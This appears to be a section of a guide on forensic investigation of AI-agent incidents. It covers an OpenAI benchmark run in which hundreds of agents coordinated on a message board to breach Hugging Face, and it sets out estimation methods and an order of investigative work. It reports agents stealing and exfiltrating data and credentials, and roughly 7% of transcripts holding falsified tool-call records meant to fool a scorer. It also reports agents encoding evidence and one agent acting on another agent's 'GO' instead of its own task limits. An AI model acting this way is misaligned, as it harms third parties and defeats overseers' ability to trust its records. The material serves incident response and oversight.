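The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. That is an average of one every 11 seconds, so Hugging Face used language models for most of the reading. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how analysis agents went through the whole action log, rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days. The disclosure gives no error rate for the agents.

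Hugging Face's team had first tried commercial models through their providers' interfaces. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the credentials in it from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident.

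Some of the evidence in the logs was unreadable because the agents had encoded it. According to noze, a plain search found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after decoding. An investigator who searches the logs without decoding them may therefore wrongly conclude that little happened.

The two accounts of how Hugging Face detected the attack seem to conflict, but both can be right if the warning signs were connected late. The disclosure credits a system that connected separate warning signs. noze's summary of the later timeline says that several security tools raised signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority as they should have.

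Investigators needed other records to establish what the agents had not done. Network logs ruled out bulk copying from an internal database, and the company's published software packages still matched their expected hashes. A matching hash is stronger evidence that a package is unaltered than a search that finds no tampering, because the search may have missed something. The agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests.

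An outside company also had copies of some of the evidence. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes a threat-intelligence service that cataloged 544 objects the agents had left in two public repositories and retrieved 510 of them. The uploads span less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. But neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI controlled these copies, so they can be used to check both companies' accounts.

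Records from outside are much weaker evidence of who was acting and why. Hugging Face's summary describes a single agent trying to steal the solutions to its test. Investigators who could read the agents' reasoning found about 700 attackers, whose main aim seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. OpenAI's account includes both motives.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood

Those investigators were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had a copy of the main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought. The data had no timestamps for individual actions, so the team had to reconstruct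 the times, and its charts may be slightly off.

Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, though a different internal model carried out most of it.

The results also depended on how broadly the team defined what it was looking for. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Under looser definitions, which also covered some other ways of tampering with the scoring, the figure was about 50%.

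OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and say they point out every redaction by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation, so the report is not independent evidence on either.

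### Testing whether the collection was complete

OpenAI had selected the transcripts, so the team needed to know how many relevant ones were missing. The collections from the first two visits had gaps, and OpenAI provided a broader one for the third. The team had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a joint project and did not learn until the third visit that it was the name of an agent.

To test whether the collection of transcripts was complete, the team sampled 100 messages from the board and traced each to its author. If an author's transcript was not in the collection, the collection had a gap. Comparing an agent's log with a mail gateway's works the same way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had the vast majority of the communication and activity related to the incident but were missing a small fraction.

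A sample of 100 messages allows only a rough estimate. If investigators traced 95 of them to their writers' transcripts, the share for the whole board would probably be between 89% and 98%. If they traced all 100, it would probably be above 97%.

Sampling messages can also make the coverage of agents look better than it is, because a few agents may write most of the messages. Suppose 200 of 1,000 agents wrote 90% of them. A collection with only those 200 agents' transcripts would pass about 90 of the 100 checks, even though the transcripts of the other 800 were missing. Investigators can avoid this by also sampling agents from the names on the board.

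Neither sample would reveal an agent that read the board without writing, or one that used a different board. Wijk and colleagues know that the agents had other, less important boards. Finding agents that only read would require the server's access log, and that log would have to identify individual agents.

### Transcripts with false entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained falsified tool-call records, which did not match what the machine had done. All the cases the team found were small tests. In the reasoning the team read, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, and the check they were guarding against did not exist in OpenAI's version of the benchmark.

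The real figure is probably higher. A language model did the search, and the team found several cases it had missed, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Investigators can estimate how much a search misses by having people read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. With *N* transcripts, of which the search flags *F*, the estimated total is

*pF* + *m*(*N* − *F*)

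where *p* is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain false entries, and *m* is the share of unflagged ones that do. Suppose all 96 flagged transcripts were correct and people found false entries in 3 of 100 unflagged ones. The estimate would be 96 + 0.03 × 1,204, or about 132 transcripts, which is 10%. The second term is uncertain with so small a sample, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 100.

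A harness's record of tool calls is normally more reliable than an agent's self-report. This is no longer true once the agent can control the machine that executes its calls, and investigators then need to confirm the record against a system the agent could not reach. For the attack on Hugging Face, the company's platform logs could provide some of that confirmation.

The other entries in an affected transcript may still be useful. The agents had to prepare the falsification, and those steps remained visible, so an investigator can look for the earliest one and give less weight to the tool records after it. Reading only a few transcripts is risky, though, because with 7% affected, a random ten have about an even chance of including at least one with a false entry.

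### Assigning actions to some 1,200 agents

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. Others refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Activity on the board therefore does not by itself show that an agent took part in the attack.

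Several agents also carried out the attack together. One found exposed credentials and posted them for the others. It later found the first way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, a second agent reproduced this, and a third got further and became a coordinator. Before the attack, another agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this earlier coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

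OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not call for it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and ran the code. The second agent prompted the action, the first carried it out, and OpenAI had set the task and run it with reduced safeguards. A log with a single field for the responsible agent would leave out most of this.

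Establishing whether the first agent would have gone ahead anyway is harder, because it would require replaying the run without the message. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the internal model that drove most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access either.

Attribution was harder still because many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, so a log entry under that credential was not enough to identify the agent. The agents also chose their own names on the board.

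Part of the cause existed before any of the runs started, so it was not in any transcript, and a method that looks for the first faulty step in a run could not find it. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution.

### Why the signals from May did not reach the responders in July

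People at OpenAI had seen the message board at least twice before Artifactory failed on 4 July. A team observed an agent using it in late May, and the responders to the 27 June alert linked it to an ExploitGym evaluation. But the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know about the board or what communication between the agents might mean.

The responders found an unauthorized user, unfamiliar plugins and changed settings, which pointed to a compromised server. They saved a copy of the server's storage before rebuilding it, but the rebuild also wiped the board. The agents had a new board a day after the evaluations resumed.

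OpenAI is still reviewing why the earlier observations did not lead to a faster response. Plausibly, they looked like different kinds of problem. In May the agents were in training, and their behavior could have been mistaken for a quirk of the model. In July the problem was an outage, which went to a security team. With a shared list of unusual agent behavior, searchable by the name of the affected system, staff might have connected them. OpenAI's remedy is clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run.

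OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by matching identifiers. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had also found that account, along with the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had already revoked.

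### Searching old transcripts, and telling the victim late

When one incident is found, similar ones may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic scanned 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a fourth. The four incidents amount to about one in 35,000 transcripts, which is too rare for sampling. The missed case shows that even a full search that found nothing would not have ruled out an incident.

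A second search, with a different model and different instructions, can help estimate how many incidents remain unfound. If the searches find *a* and *b* incidents and have *c* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. Suppose the first finds three and the second finds four, including two of the first three. Together they have found five incidents, and the estimate is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, so one is probably still missing. The estimate will be too low if both searches overlook the same kind of incident, and it is very rough with numbers this small.

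Delay was the problem in the Australian case, because an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026 but the government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in November. Reliably reconstructing such a breach requires both the developer's transcript of the agent's run and the portal operator's server logs. An operator that deletes its logs after 60 days would have lost those from June by September. In the Hugging Face case, the companies were comparing credentials a week after the intrusion ended.

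### An order of work

These cases suggest the following order for an investigation.

1. Cut off the agents' access, then copy everything they could write to before repairing it, including shared storage and outside accounts. Keep the exact model under restricted access, since replays may need it.
2. Warn everyone who may be affected and ask them to stop deleting logs. Give them account names, hostnames and times to search for.
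3. Search earlier alerts and staff reports for the names of the affected systems, including alerts that someone has closed. At OpenAI, this would have moved the start of the investigation from July back to May.
4. Build the timeline from records the agents could not change, with all times in UTC. Add the transcripts afterwards, and mark the point from which each agent could have falsified its entries.
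5. Decode the material before searching it. Use a model that will accept it, and have people check samples of both what the model flags and what it passes over.
6. Test for missing records by sampling from one source and looking for the match in another, in both directions.
7. For each harmful action, name separately the agent that carried it out, the agents that supplied the means or the instruction, and the people who set the task and permissions. State whether each link is recorded, inferred or declared.
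8. Report the known gaps along with the findings, and revise both when new records turn up. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their report after their second and third visits.

A small incident takes fewer people to handle, but the steps come in much the same order. Suppose the colleague in the recall example learns a week later that the company never paused sales. The operator would save the trace and the delivered copy of briefing.md, then warn the journalist who received the expanded version. The saved input to the file-writing call would show whether the statement came from article B, a search extract or neither. The operator would then search the agent's other briefings for statements that their cited pages do not support, and use the mail gateway's log to find who received those briefings.
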